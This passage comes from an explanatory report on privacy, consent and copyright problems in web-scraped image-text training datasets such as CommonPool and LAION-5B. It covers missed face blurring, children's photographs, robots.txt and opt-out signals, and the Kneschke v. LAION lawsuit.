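They then looked at websites that had joined American schemes for complying with children's privacy law. These sites supplied 315 pairs in the sample, which implies that CommonPool contains between 272,000 and 358,000 such pairs. Only 14 of the 315 showed a child's face, which makes the estimate less alarming.

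Cameras and phones can also write hidden details, called Exif tags, into image files. These may record the time, the place and the camera owner's name. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location tag. The researchers re-read a random 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%. Roughly 6% of the images with exact coordinates also had a full name in their tags. If those rates hold across the whole dataset, CommonPool links to about 29 million pictures with exact coordinates, of which some 1.7 million also carry a full name. The name is often the photographer's, but a family picture taken at home can still reveal where the people in it live.

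This metadata would be easy to clean, since software can delete every tag without interpreting any of them. CommonPool's download script instead copies the tags out of each image and stores them alongside it.

### Blurring faces with a detector that misses one in ten

To detect faces, CommonPool's curators chose SCRFD, a free and fast detector, and compared its precision and recall with those of Rekognition, Amazon's commercial service. Precision is the share of detections that are faces, and recall is the share of faces that the detector finds.

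| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SCRFD | 75.9% | 90.5% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 86.1% | 93.8% |

A recall of 90.5% may sound adequate, but the number of people it leaves exposed depends on how many faces there are. In a random 100,000 pairs, Hong and colleagues found that SCRFD reported at least one face in about 25,000, which would be 3.2 billion images in CommonPool. A rough estimate of the images it missed is

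missed = flagged × precision × (1 − recall) / recall

With SCRFD's figures, this comes to about 250 million images. Rekognition would have missed nearly 170 million of the same faces, and a detector with 99% recall would have missed about 27 million. These figures are approximate, partly because the curators may have measured recall by face rather than by image, but no plausible improvement in the detector would bring the number close to zero.

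A direct count in the audit supports this order of magnitude. Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on the same 100,000 pairs and found 1,445 images in which it reported a face and SCRFD reported none. They looked at all 1,445 and found human faces in 854, drawings in 357 and no face in 234. They then noted what else each of the 854 images revealed.

| Unblurred images | In 100,000 pairs | Implied for CommonPool |
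|---|---|---|
| With a human face | 854 | 109 million |
| Also showing or naming a location | 155 | 20 million |
| Also giving a name | 52 | 7 million |
| Showing a child clearly under 13 | 48 | 6 million |

Allowing for sampling error, the first total is an estimated 100 to 119 million. It leaves out faces that both detectors missed, as well as about 1,500 images in which SCRFD found some of the faces but fewer than Rekognition did.

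Many of these people would be hard to recognise, because most of the missed faces cover fewer than 400 pixels, about 20 by 20. The missed faces are also darker than the ones SCRFD detected and, according to Rekognition's age estimates, younger. Earlier studies had found that detectors work less well on darker skin, but the brightness of a picture also depends on its lighting, so the audit does not establish that SCRFD protects some groups less than others.

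Blurring a face doesn't make a person anonymous, since hair, clothes and posture remain visible. In the sample, 142 image-text pairs linked somebody's full name to a religion, an ethnicity or a sexual orientation. Of these, 139 showed a face, and the face detector SCRFD had marked faces in 119, where blurring would have hidden the marked faces but not the names.

Users can also turn off blurring with a setting in the download script. The table of links includes the position of every detected face, so someone can use it to crop faces from the images and collect them.

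Blurring still protects a large number of people. Gadre and colleagues found that models trained on blurred pictures did about as well on their tests as models trained on the originals. This is a good reason to set the detector to blur anything that might be a face. It would then blur more things that aren't faces, with little effect on the model, but it would also catch more real faces and protect millions more people.

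### Asking for a photograph to be removed

Curators have offered to remove items that automatic cleaning misses if people ask. Hugging Face connects CommonPool's table to a tool from the company Spawning that lets people search for their data and request its removal. To use the tool, a person has to know that the dataset exists and suspect that they are in it, and few people whose pictures were taken from the web have any reason to do so.

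*Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (Ars Technica, 2022) describes a patient who discovered her medical photographs through LAION-5B. In September 2022, she uploaded a recent picture of herself to Have I Been Trained, a website for searching the dataset. It returned two photographs of her face that her surgeon had taken in 2013, before and after a procedure. She had signed a form that allowed him to use them only privately. The surgeon died in 2018, and she suspects that the files left his practice after that. While checking her story, Ars Technica's reporter found thousands of similar pictures of patients.

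A friend asked on LAION's public chat server how to have the photographs removed. LAION's engineer referred the friend to the hosting website and suggested that people could also compile and circulate a list of web addresses for developers to avoid. Anyone who read such a list could use it to find the private photographs.

LAION had a removal form for Europeans under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. According to The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample*, LAION acted on such requests only if the dataset linked the image to identifying details, such as a name, telephone number or address. The patient's photographs had no such details attached, yet she had found them by searching with another picture of herself, so the rule is hard to defend for pictures of faces.

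LAION's *Questions, answered* similarly separates general requests to remove content from those about personal data. LAION answers general requests by saying that it stores no original images and so has "nothing to remove", and refers people to the host. A separate procedure for personal data covers a name or image that appears in a web address or the accompanying metadata. LAION's lawyers also told a German stock photographer who wanted his pictures taken out that it kept only a database of links. He then received an invoice for $1,000, as PetaPixel's *AI Image Dataset Demands Money from Photographer Who Requested Removal* (2023) reports.

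If the host deletes a photograph on request, anyone who later runs the download script will not get it from that site. But the photograph may be on other sites, and deleting it does not remove copies that people have already made. By the time of the audit, Hugging Face had counted 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, half a million of them in October 2024 alone. The total includes smaller subsets and repeat downloads, so the number of people with a copy must be lower, but no one has a list of them. A person who wanted every copy deleted would have to write to each developer separately.

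Models trained on the photograph are another problem. Stability AI's chief executive told Ars Technica that the company could adjust a trained model to reduce the influence of particular images, but described no plan to do this at people's request.

Companies with private training data also accept privacy requests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a procedure for requests about personal data in its training material, including data from public websites. However, outsiders have no index of that material, so they can't search it as the patient did.

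Search tools that let people find their own pictures in a dataset can also let others find them. Somebody with a picture of a former partner could search for more as easily as the patient searched for her own. LAION's original search page is no longer online, but anyone can run the code on their own computer. Curators could reduce this risk by verifying people's identities and letting them search only for themselves, but that would require collecting more personal information.

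### Children's photographs in LAION-5B

The campaign group Human Rights Watch searched LAION-5B for children, who could not be expected to search for themselves. In June 2024, it reported 170 photographs of Brazilian children, from births to teenage parties (Human Rights Watch, 2024). In July, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported 190 photographs of Australian children. By September, Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) put the total at 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children.

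Many of the children were easy to trace, because a caption or web address gave a name, a place or a date. One caption gave the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool. Many photographs came from family blogs, schools or hired photographers, and Human Rights Watch could not find them through an ordinary web search. One was a frame from an "unlisted" YouTube video, which doesn't appear in the site's search results and is meant for people who have the link.

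LAION confirmed that the dataset contained the photographs and that some came with sensitive information, but it disputed other findings. It found private information behind only some of the 399 links that Human Rights Watch had sent and could not confirm anything sensitive behind many others. It removed every match from Re-LAION-5B as a precaution.

The totals are hard to compare, since one link can lead to a picture of several children. The two organisations also seem to have applied different tests. Human Rights Watch objects to any use of an identifiable child's photograph without consent, while LAION looked for private information. LAION does not say how many links it confirmed or how it defines "private", so nobody else can check how far the two disagree.

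Human Rights Watch found 190 Australian children in LAION-5B and calls this a significant undercount because it reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 pairs. Finding so many in such a small random sample would be extremely unlikely, so the researchers must have searched for likely pictures, and the fraction they reviewed can't be used to estimate a total. The count is still very probably a significant undercount. The CommonPool audit did use a random sample, and its count of unblurred young children implies about six million such images in CommonPool, which overlaps substantially with LAION-5B.

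Human Rights Watch and LAION also disagree about whether models trained on LAION-5B can reproduce the photographs in it. Human Rights Watch argues that they can, while LAION denies that they can reproduce personal data exactly. But in 2023, in research cited by Hong and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted more than a thousand training images from several image generators, some nearly identical to the originals. This proves that such copying is possible, but not that it is likely for any particular child's photograph. Someone can also use a model to make a fake picture of a child it wasn't trained on by supplying a photograph of that child.

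LAION argued that taking the photographs off the public web was the most effective protection, and urged Human Rights Watch to contact the children's guardians. Recent events in Australia lend this some support. According to Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026), the country's online safety regulator received over 100 reports between January and March 2026 about anonymous accounts that misused images from schools' websites and social media pages. Removing a link from a dataset would not have prevented this misuse. But LAION's advice relies on parents to correct a problem they don't know about, and there may be nobody able to delete an old photograph on a dead relative's blog.

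### What "publicly available" means

Curators and developers often defend scraping by saying the data was already public. How well this works legally depends on where they are. Several American states exempt "publicly available" information from their privacy laws. In California the exemption covers government records, widely distributed media, and information that a business has a reasonable basis to believe the person lawfully made public. It does not cover information that someone shared with a restricted audience, or biometric data, such as a face scan, that a business collected without the person's knowledge. Oregon has a similar exemption.

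Hong and colleagues argue that CommonPool as a whole does not qualify, because software that copies billions of links collects no information about who posted a picture or for whom. A developer therefore has no reasonable basis for believing that the person in a picture made it public. This argument fits the leaked medical photographs and pictures of wedding guests well, but it is weaker for press photographs and for portraits that people published themselves.

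This is the researchers' reading of the law, not a court's. They also propose amending the exemption to exclude indiscriminately scraped data, children's data and biometric data. The amendment would be less necessary if the existing wording clearly excluded them. Oregon, for example, requires consent before anyone processes a young child's personal data, but its definition of personal data excludes anything that counts as publicly available. A developer could therefore argue that the consent rule doesn't apply to a child's picture in a newspaper.

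These laws don't cover some curators. California's law applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as $25 million in annual revenue, so it probably exempts an academic group that compiles a dataset but not a large company that trains on it.

The GDPR has no general exemption for public data. A recognisable face on an open blog is personal data, and anyone who processes it needs a legal basis. Since the curators did not ask for consent, the most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which a curator or developer must weigh against the interests and reasonable expectations of the people concerned. Hong and colleagues doubt that somebody who posted a picture years before image generators existed could have expected this use. European guidelines addressed scraping in 2026.

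The GDPR is stricter about sensitive data such as health information. It permits the use of sensitive details that a person has "manifestly made public", but that doesn't cover a patient whose surgeon's files leaked. Research with proper safeguards can qualify for a separate exception, which a company training a commercial product would find much harder to use.

The legal dispute reflects a disagreement about privacy itself. One view is that information is either secret or public, and that people who put it on the web give up any claim to control it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it, an idea she calls contextual integrity. For example, a résumé includes a home address because an employer may need it. When a crawler copies that address into a training set, the address is no less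 secret than before, but it is now used for a purpose its owner never considered.

Legal scholars add that people rely on being hard to find. Anyone can open a photograph on a family blog with a dozen readers, but almost no strangers will see it. A searchable index removes much of that protection. Human Rights Watch, for example, found children's photographs through LAION-5B that it did not find through ordinary search.

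The contextual view describes these harms better than the division into secret and public, but it is hard to apply. Software would have to work out why somebody posted each picture, and the people in it often had different reasons from the person who posted it. If curators could include only pictures whose context clearly permits training, they would have to exclude most photographs of private individuals. Hong and colleagues would accept that result, and recommend datasets whose contributors have volunteered.

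### The curators' replies

CommonPool's curators disclosed the risk in their datasheet, writing that it is "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset", and they present face blurring as a way to avoid making such content more accessible. This warning helps a developer decide whether to download the table, but it does nothing for the people in the pictures, who have no reason to read a datasheet.

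Like LAION, the curators intended their dataset for academic research, and they do not condone using it to train deployed models. Much of the use of such data has been academic. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, counts hundreds of academic projects that relied on LAION-5B, but it also lists Midjourney, a commercial image generator, among the models partly trained on it. Research use may qualify a curator for a legal exemption, but it does not make a leaked medical photograph any less private.

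The dataset distributors' remaining defence, that they share links and not images, is true of the pictures but not of the captions, which are stored in the index itself. When a family deletes a photograph, the link stops working, but a caption with a child's name, age and preschool stays in every copy of the index. Human Rights Watch could find no other online source for the details in one caption about two boys.

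## Whether consent can be read from a scraped dataset

Using a photograph from the web can involve permission from three parties. The person pictured may agree to appear in public, or to one particular use of the picture. The owner of the image, usually the photographer, may license others to copy it. The site operator decides which programs may visit the pages. None of them can give permission for the others, so a site operator who allows crawlers does not license users' photographs by doing so, and a photographer's licence does not bind the person pictured.

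Curators of web-scale datasets don't ask the people whose data they collect for consent. If they claim to have it, they infer it from signals such as a robots.txt file, a copyright notice or a watermark.

### What LAION inferred from robots.txt

In LAION-5B's datasheet, Schuhmann and colleagues answer the question about consent by saying they follow each site's robots.txt file, "thus users consent to their sites being crawled". They concede that the people in the photographs might not have agreed to the upload.

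A robots.txt file is weak evidence of consent even from the site's operator. It mainly lists what crawlers should leave alone, so an operator who has never heard of it counts as consenting. On a photo-sharing site, the operator writes the file, and the users who post the pictures can't change it. Any permission is also narrow, since Common Crawl's program visited a page to archive it, whereas LAION downloaded the image file, often from another company's server, and published its address for people who train models.

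Elsewhere in the datasheet, the curators make the broader assumption that any data they found "was intended to be shared freely", though they acknowledge that some websites may have posted confidential material.

Later curators have built on this reasoning. *Privacy-Aware Visual Language Models* (2024) introduces a dataset of sensitive pictures drawn from Re-LAION-5B. Its datasheet acknowledges that the people shown did not consent, but says that the images were already public and that this is standard practice. It also says that nobody notified these people directly, and adds that Re-LAION-5B has an Apache 2.0 licence. LAION granted that licence over its own table of links, so it includes no permission from anyone in the pictures.

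### Copyright marks in 2.55% of English pairs

Lee and colleagues looked for traces of consent and refusal in CommonPool. They downloaded the images with English captions that were still available from two of its smaller releases, 4.8 million from one and 47.7 million from the other. They searched the captions and any text in the images for copyright notices such as "©". They also checked whether the copyright field in each image's Exif metadata was filled in. The table gives the results for the larger release.

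| Where the copyright mark appeared | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 98,555 | 0.21% |
| Words printed in the image | 38,697 | 0.08% |
| Exif copyright field | 1.09 million | 2.28% |
| At least one of these | 1.22 million | 2.55% |

The full CommonPool is a hundred times larger than this release, so the researchers estimate that it contains about 122 million English pairs with a copyright mark. The estimate is conservative because it leaves out images behind dead links. If those images had marks at the same rate, the total would be about 160 million.

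The three searches found almost entirely different images. In the smaller release, they produced 123,843 hits on 123,096 images, so at most 747 images turned up in more than one search. A curator who checked only the captions would have found about 8% of the marked images.

In the United States, copyright protects a photograph automatically, and a copyright mark mainly makes it harder for a copier to plead ignorance. Most of the unmarked photographs are therefore probably under copyright too. Some marked ones may carry a licence that allows broad reuse, so a mark is not quite a refusal. A curator can use the marks to find owners who have asserted their rights, but not to determine which pictures are permitted.

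### Watermarks that software cannot reliably find

A watermark is a more deliberate sign, because somebody has altered the picture to show who owns it or to discourage copying. Lee and colleagues manually checked 955 random CommonPool images and found watermarks on 106, or 11%. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is between 9% and 13%, or 1.2 to 1.7 billion images in the full dataset. Watermarks are several times as common as all the copyright marks combined.

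People can spot watermarks easily, but nobody can look at 12.8 billion images, and the researchers found that software detects watermarks poorly. Of the four detectors they tried, one had 97% precision and 96% recall on a standard test, but only 43% precision and 52% recall on the CommonPool images. Half of the standard test's images had watermarks, compared with 11% in CommonPool, and this difference alone would have lowered precision to about 83%. The rest of the drop occurred because web images often contain signs, slogans and product names, which the detectors tended to mistake for watermarks. The best of the four on CommonPool, a model built to read text in images, reached 51% precision and 59% recall.

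LAION-5B's table includes a watermark score for each image-text pair, which a developer could use to leave out pictures whose owners had marked them. Lee and colleagues checked 1,308 random images from LAION-5B and found watermarks on 176. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the score had a precision of 34% and a recall of 51%. A developer who dropped every image in this sample above the threshold would discard 264, of which 174 had no watermark. They would keep 86 watermarked images, and the share of watermarked images would fall only from 13.5% to 8.2%. The score therefore gives owners little protection, and a developer who relies on it may wrongly believe that the watermarked images are gone.

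### Terms of service at the 50 largest sources

Site operators can state their wishes in their terms of service. Two people read the terms for the 50 web domains that supplied the most English image-text pairs and sorted the terms by what they allowed. About 60% of the pairs from these domains came under terms that forbid scraping. For 57.1% of the pairs, the terms forbid scraping without mentioning AI, and for 3.2% they forbid both scraping and AI use. A third of the pairs came under terms that limit use to personal, research or non-commercial purposes.

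The 50 domains account for about 45% of the English pairs studied, so the finding establishes a ban for roughly 27% of them. It can't be generalized to CommonPool as a whole, because the other 55% of pairs come from many smaller sites whose terms nobody has read.

Even for the largest sources, the researchers could not always read the right terms, because CommonPool's curators, like LAION's, kept the image address but not the page address. Of the pairs from the top 50 domains, 27.1% came from content delivery networks and 18.6% from website hosting services. For an image hosted at amazonaws.com, the terms are Amazon's, which don't show what the shop, blog or photographer using Amazon's servers permits. For 46.9% of the pairs, the available terms specified no licence.

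Some of the 60% may come from websites that would have allowed scraping, and some of the other 40% may come from websites that forbade it. With the page addresses, an auditor could have looked up the terms that applied.

### One photograph from page to download

The missing address also affects later refusals. Suppose the wedding photographer's firm publishes its gallery in 2021, with the page on its own website and the image file on a storage company's server.

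1. Common Crawl's program, CCBot, reads the firm's robots.txt file, finds no ban and archives the page.
2. The curator's software copies the image address and the alt-text from the archive but leaves out the page address.
3. The curator downloads the image, computes its CLIP score and publishes the link.
4. In 2024 the firm bans CCBot and OpenAI's GPTBot in its robots.txt file, and adds a ban on AI training to its terms.
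5. In 2026 a developer runs the download script, which requests the image from the storage company's server.

CommonPool's script never visits the firm's website, where both refusals appear. Copying the bans on CCBot and GPTBot to the storage server wouldn't help either, because the script doesn't identify itself as either bot by default.

Lee and colleagues collected the current robots.txt files from the servers behind the top 50 domains. These files covered about 1.13 million images in the smaller release. The table shows how many of those images were on servers that ban a given crawler entirely.

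| Crawler | Images on servers that ban it | Share of images covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 538,431 | 48% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 313,920 | 28% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 262,029 | 23% |
| claudebot (Anthropic) | 224,199 | 20% |
| Any crawler without a rule of its own | 18,595 | 2% |
| googlebot-image (Google image search) | 0 | 0% |

Website operators evidently want search engines to find their pictures and AI companies to stay away. But a developer who runs CommonPool's script to train a model falls under the general rule for unnamed crawlers, so can fetch nearly all of these images.

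Lee and colleagues suggest that the bans on CCBot were added after Common Crawl's visit, since its crawler obeys robots.txt. That is likely in many cases, but some bans could already have been in place. The researchers checked the servers that hold the images, while Common Crawl needed to visit only the pages that link to them. An image server could therefore have banned CCBot all along, and links to its images would still have entered the archive.

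By publishing links, the curators also leave the decision about consent to the developer, who has less information than they had. Lee and colleagues hold the developer responsible for following each site's terms, because the developer does the scraping. Many developers may not realise this and may assume that the curators of a well-known public dataset have already dealt with consent. Lee and colleagues want curators to publish page addresses, and either to warn users plainly or to distribute the images themselves and respect the owners' wishes. The second option would give responsibility to the curators, who are best placed to check consent, but no curator could do this for billions of images with the evidence these datasets contain.

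### More refusals, often set by somebody else

*Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Longpre and others of three text datasets, is the best-known study of website restrictions on AI crawlers. Lee and colleagues credit it with finding that restrictions were growing in both robots.txt files and terms of service, and that the two often contradict each other. Lawenda (2026) reports in *Who sets the consent signal?* that the audit found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 sources that supplied the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample.

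Newer counts cover such different sets of sites that they can't be combined into one trend. Lawenda cites a finding that 48% of leading news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023, and a 2025 finding that 10.6% of the million most popular sites blocked GPTBot completely. In October 2026 Lawenda checked 3.4 million ordinary and popular websites in five countries and found that the share refusing AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Sites on a list of the web's most popular were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to refuse as the others.

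The Czech and Slovak refusal rates come mostly from one company, Shoptet, a platform for online shops that writes its customers' robots.txt files. Archived copies show that between August and September 2026 a line refusing AI training appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops. Shoptet preselects this refusal in its settings, and owners can change it. Without that line, the share of Czech sites refusing would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

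Lawenda calls such a signal delegated consent, because an intermediary sets it on behalf of its users. On platforms that refuse by default, between 60% and 95% of sites carry the refusal, compared with at most 2.1% on platforms where owners have to switch it on. On the website builder Squarespace, the figure is 0.19%. A Shoptet shop's refusal may therefore reflect only a setting its owner never saw, and the lack of a refusal on a Squarespace site is equally poor evidence that its owner wants to contribute to a training set.

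Many websites that ban AI crawlers by name don't ban CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, which matters most for open image-text datasets. The share that do ban it ranges from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. Curators can use Common Crawl's archive to collect pictures from the rest.

Sites that ban CCBot disappear from Common Crawl's records, so counting refusals from those records gives too low a number. Lawenda tested this with 10,000 random domains from Slovakia's public registry. Of the reachable sites, 4.30% refused AI training, compared with 2.94% of those that Common Crawl had also recorded. The archive's list therefore missed about a third of the refusals.

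### Kneschke v. LAION

A German lawsuit over one photograph may decide which refusals have legal force in Europe. PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024) reports that Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, found many of his pictures in a LAION dataset in April 2023. He asked LAION to remove them and then sued. The case concerns the copy LAION made in the second half of 2021, when it downloaded a preview image from a photo agency's website to check whether the caption matched the image. It does not concern the link LAION published or any later training.

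The agency's website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Whether that ban has legal effect depends on two exceptions in German copyright law. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) describes both in a translation of the court's press release. Section 44b lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis to obtain information, unless the owner has reserved that use. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. Section 60d lets non-commercial research organisations copy works for scientific research, and its text gives owners no right to refuse.

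The Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed the claim in 2024 under the research exception. It also suggested that the agency's ban might be machine-readable, since language models can process ordinary sentences. The Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025, holding that both exceptions covered the download and that he had not shown that software could read the ban in 2021.

According to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, the court's test is whether software could interpret a reservation well enough for an automated process to leave the work alone, judged by the technology available when the copying took place. The agency's ban did not mention data mining, so a program would have had to work out from the wording whether the ban applied. *LAION Round 2* doubts that a court would reach the same result for a copy made in 2025, when language models that could do this were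 common.

By this reasoning, a developer who runs the download script for LAION's index in 2026 makes a new copy, so a plain-language ban that LAION could ignore in 2021 might bind the developer. But without the page address, the developer's software cannot find the ban. A company training a commercial model also could not rely on the exception for non-commercial research.

Other European courts have set different standards for a valid reservation. In 2024 an Amsterdam court required one that automated systems can detect and process in practice. According to Lawenda, the court found that a robots.txt file naming only certain AI crawlers was insufficient. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted a ban on scraping stated on an ordinary web page. National laws also differ, since Slovak law requires no particular form, while Polish law requires a machine-readable format with metadata.

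Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. According to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, so the remaining question is whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining requires large amounts of data, so comparing one picture with one caption does not qualify. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, described the court as poised to refer the dispute to the European Union's top court. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision.

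If Kneschke wins on the wording of refusals but the research exception also stands, the ruling would not help copyright owners much against a curator like LAION. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to respect valid reservations, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But as Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* points out, this duty does not apply to LAION for its dataset, because LAION is not the model's provider. The case also concerns only the photographer's copyright, so no ruling in it will settle what a person in a photograph agreed to.

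### Registries, signals and asking first

Proposals for expressing consent differ mainly in how much work they require of owners and collectors, and in what happens when an owner does nothing.

| Scheme | What the owner does | What the collector does | Owner who does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out registry | Learns that it exists and registers works | Checks the registry and drops matches | Included |
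| Crawler names in robots.txt | Lists each unwanted crawler, if able to edit the file | Uses a recognisable name and obeys | Included, unless a platform refuses by default |
| Signal about purpose | Publishes one refusal of AI training for the whole site | Reads the signal and keeps it with the record | Included, unless a platform refuses by default |
| Opt-in | Grants permission for training | Collects only what has permission | Excluded |

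The best-known registry belongs to Spawning, the company whose tool Hugging Face attached to CommonPool. Registries suit professional artists who follow the subject and have a body of work to protect. Lee and colleagues object that many owners don't know anyone is scraping their work, so a system that treats unregistered owners as willing hides the lack of consent.

Robots.txt makes site owners list crawlers by name and update the list whenever a new one appears. Signals about permitted uses avoid this problem. The TDM Reservation Protocol, published by a web standards community group in 2024, lets a site reserve its rights in a small file, in the page's code or in the information its server sends with each page. Content Signals, which the network company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, add a line to robots.txt with separate permissions for search and AI training, so a shop can stay in search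 results while refusing training.

Adoption is uneven. In Lawenda's survey, the TDM Reservation Protocol was the main mechanism for at most 1.73% of refusals in any country. Content Signals accounted for 81% of Czech refusals, but largely because of Shoptet. The European Commission consulted on a list of recognised protocols from December 2025 to January 2026 and had not published one by October.

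Both kinds of signal come from a website, and a dataset keeps them only if its curator records them. Nobody can look them up later without the page address, as the developers of Apertus 1.5 found. A site-wide signal also applies the site operator's choice to every picture on the site, whoever owns the picture.

Lee and colleagues favour opt-in, with a single protocol that every collector treats as authoritative. One candidate they mention is Humans Commons, a recent set of licences for this purpose that few people have adopted so far. Opt-in is easiest for owners who want to be left alone, but collectors would lose every picture whose owner never considered the question. Lawenda's figures suggest that this would be a large number, since hardly any owners change a setting that nobody points out to them. Some of the loss would fall on smaller languages, which already have little material on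 the web.

Platforms could reduce that loss by asking. Since July 2025 Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers, and a recorded answer is much better evidence than a default setting or no answer. But the answer still comes from whoever runs the website. The wedding guest, who controls neither the site nor the file, would have a say only if the people pictured also had to opt in, as they did when Sony AI collected signed consent forms for FHIBE.

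### Cara's NoAI tags

Even a clear refusal by both the image owners and the site operator may not stop a scraper. The photographer Zhang Jingna founded Cara, a social platform for artists, because other art sites welcomed AI scrapers or did little to keep them out. Cara has 1.5 million registered users, and its pages carry "NoAI" tags, which tell automated visitors not to use the images for AI. Nanda (2026) reports in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* that people still scraped the site three times in August 2026.

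The first scraper, who used the name Heft, took more than 12 million images and left Zhang with a few thousand dollars in server costs. Heft had thought of the pictures as open source and considered it fair to take them for the greater good of developing new AI models. After seeing how upset the artists were, Heft apologised and took the data down. By then a second person, who had never scraped before, had copied the idea using generative AI tools and released another set of Cara's images on Hugging Face. It was still there on 25 August, despite many requests to remove it.

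The meaning of the tags was clear. They were machine-readable and expressed the platform's purpose, which the artists knew when they joined. But a tag is only a request, as Cara warns users on its help page. Someone who later downloads the images from Hugging Face may not see the tags, because they are on Cara's pages and stay with the images only if a scraper deliberately copies them.

Stronger measures would make Cara less useful to its members. In July 2026, Singapore's data protection authority issued guidelines that allow developers to scrape publicly available personal data without consent, but it told them to assess carefully whether data behind a paywall or a registration page still counts as publicly available. Cara's artists could hide their pictures behind such a barrier, but many post work online to attract commissions. Zhang has raised $70,000 for legal action. She and Heft are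 also building a tool called Lantern, which will help artists check whether anyone has scraped their work and locate the copies.

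## Whether open release and disclosure laws make datasets checkable

Cara's artists could find their pictures on Hugging Face because the person who scraped them had published the dataset. If a company had taken the same pictures for a private dataset, the artists might never have found out.

Nearly all the large public audits of image-text data have examined LAION's datasets or CommonPool, because their curators let anyone download the index. In their 2023 audit, Birhane and colleagues contrast these with the private data behind OpenAI's DALL-E and Google's ALIGN and Parti. Outsiders could try some of those models but could not search the data, and the companies' papers left out important details of how they had collected it. The public therefore knows most about the harmful content in the most open datasets. The private ones may be no cleaner, since they often come from the same web.

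### What an audit costs

Sponsors have been more willing to pay for collecting data than for checking it. Hugging Face, Stability AI and Doodlebot funded LAION-5B. Two of the five people who audited its English captions were independent researchers. The team lacked the computing power to score every caption, so it scored 16 million, about 0.6% of the total in the two LAION datasets it compared. Hong and colleagues searched 0.1% of CommonPool, and Human Rights Watch reviewed less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B.

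How much sampling can narrow the gap between collection and auditing costs depends on how common the problem is. If a quick look at each pair costs two cents, measuring a common problem with 1,000 random pairs costs $20. Finding something that occurs once in a million pairs requires three million pairs and costs $60,000, twelve times what LAION's team expected to pay to collect a billion pairs. Some checks also take much longer than a quick look, such as confirming that a résumé belongs to a real person.

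Being allowed to inspect a dataset also doesn't mean that anyone will. LAION-5B had been public for about a year and a half when Stanford researchers began searching it for known abuse images.

### Whether audits drive developers into secrecy

Curators who publish a dataset risk criticism and lawsuits that companies with secret datasets mostly avoid. LAION had to withdraw LAION-5B for eight months and has spent years defending a lawsuit over one photograph. Other developers might respond by publishing nothing, and audits would then leave the public knowing less about datasets than before.

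OpenAI and Google had already kept the data for CLIP and ALIGN private when the first detailed audit of LAION-400M appeared in late 2021, which suggests that audits did not start the secrecy. Copyright is a likelier reason for secrecy today. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) write in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their training data. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion. Audits and copyright overlap as explanations, though, because a photographer can use an audit's findings in court.

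The evidence is stronger for the opposite worry, that openness spreads harmful data, because nobody can recall the copies of LAION-5B that people downloaded before LAION withdrew it. A private dataset may contain the same photographs, but strangers can't search it. LAION is also right that openness lets a community correct the data, as the repaired version shows.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a curator could let someone independent examine the data without making it available for anyone to copy. That would keep the benefit of open release and avoid the harm.

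### Training data in the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, measures how much companies disclose about their models. For the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models as of May 2025. Twelve questions cover how a company acquired its data, such as which five public datasets contributed most and what its web crawler is called. Five more cover the data's size, languages and subjects, whether a third party has direct access to it, and whether an outsider could reproduce it.

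The companies averaged 31% for acquisition and 15% for properties, the lowest result for any topic. Eight of the 13 scored zero on properties. IBM scored full marks on both, which shows that a company can answer these questions if it chooses to.

IBM and AI21 Labs scored highest and second highest on acquisition, but their models handle only text. The table shows the eight companies whose models accept images.

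| Company | Model | Acquisition (out of 12) | Properties (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 7 | 2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 1 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 0 | 0 |

Together they scored 21 of a possible 96 points on acquisition and 3 of 40 on properties. Writer earned 7 of the 21 points and 2 of the 3. Midjourney's model was the only one in the Index that produces images. Stability AI did not reply to the researchers' invitation, and Adobe declined it.

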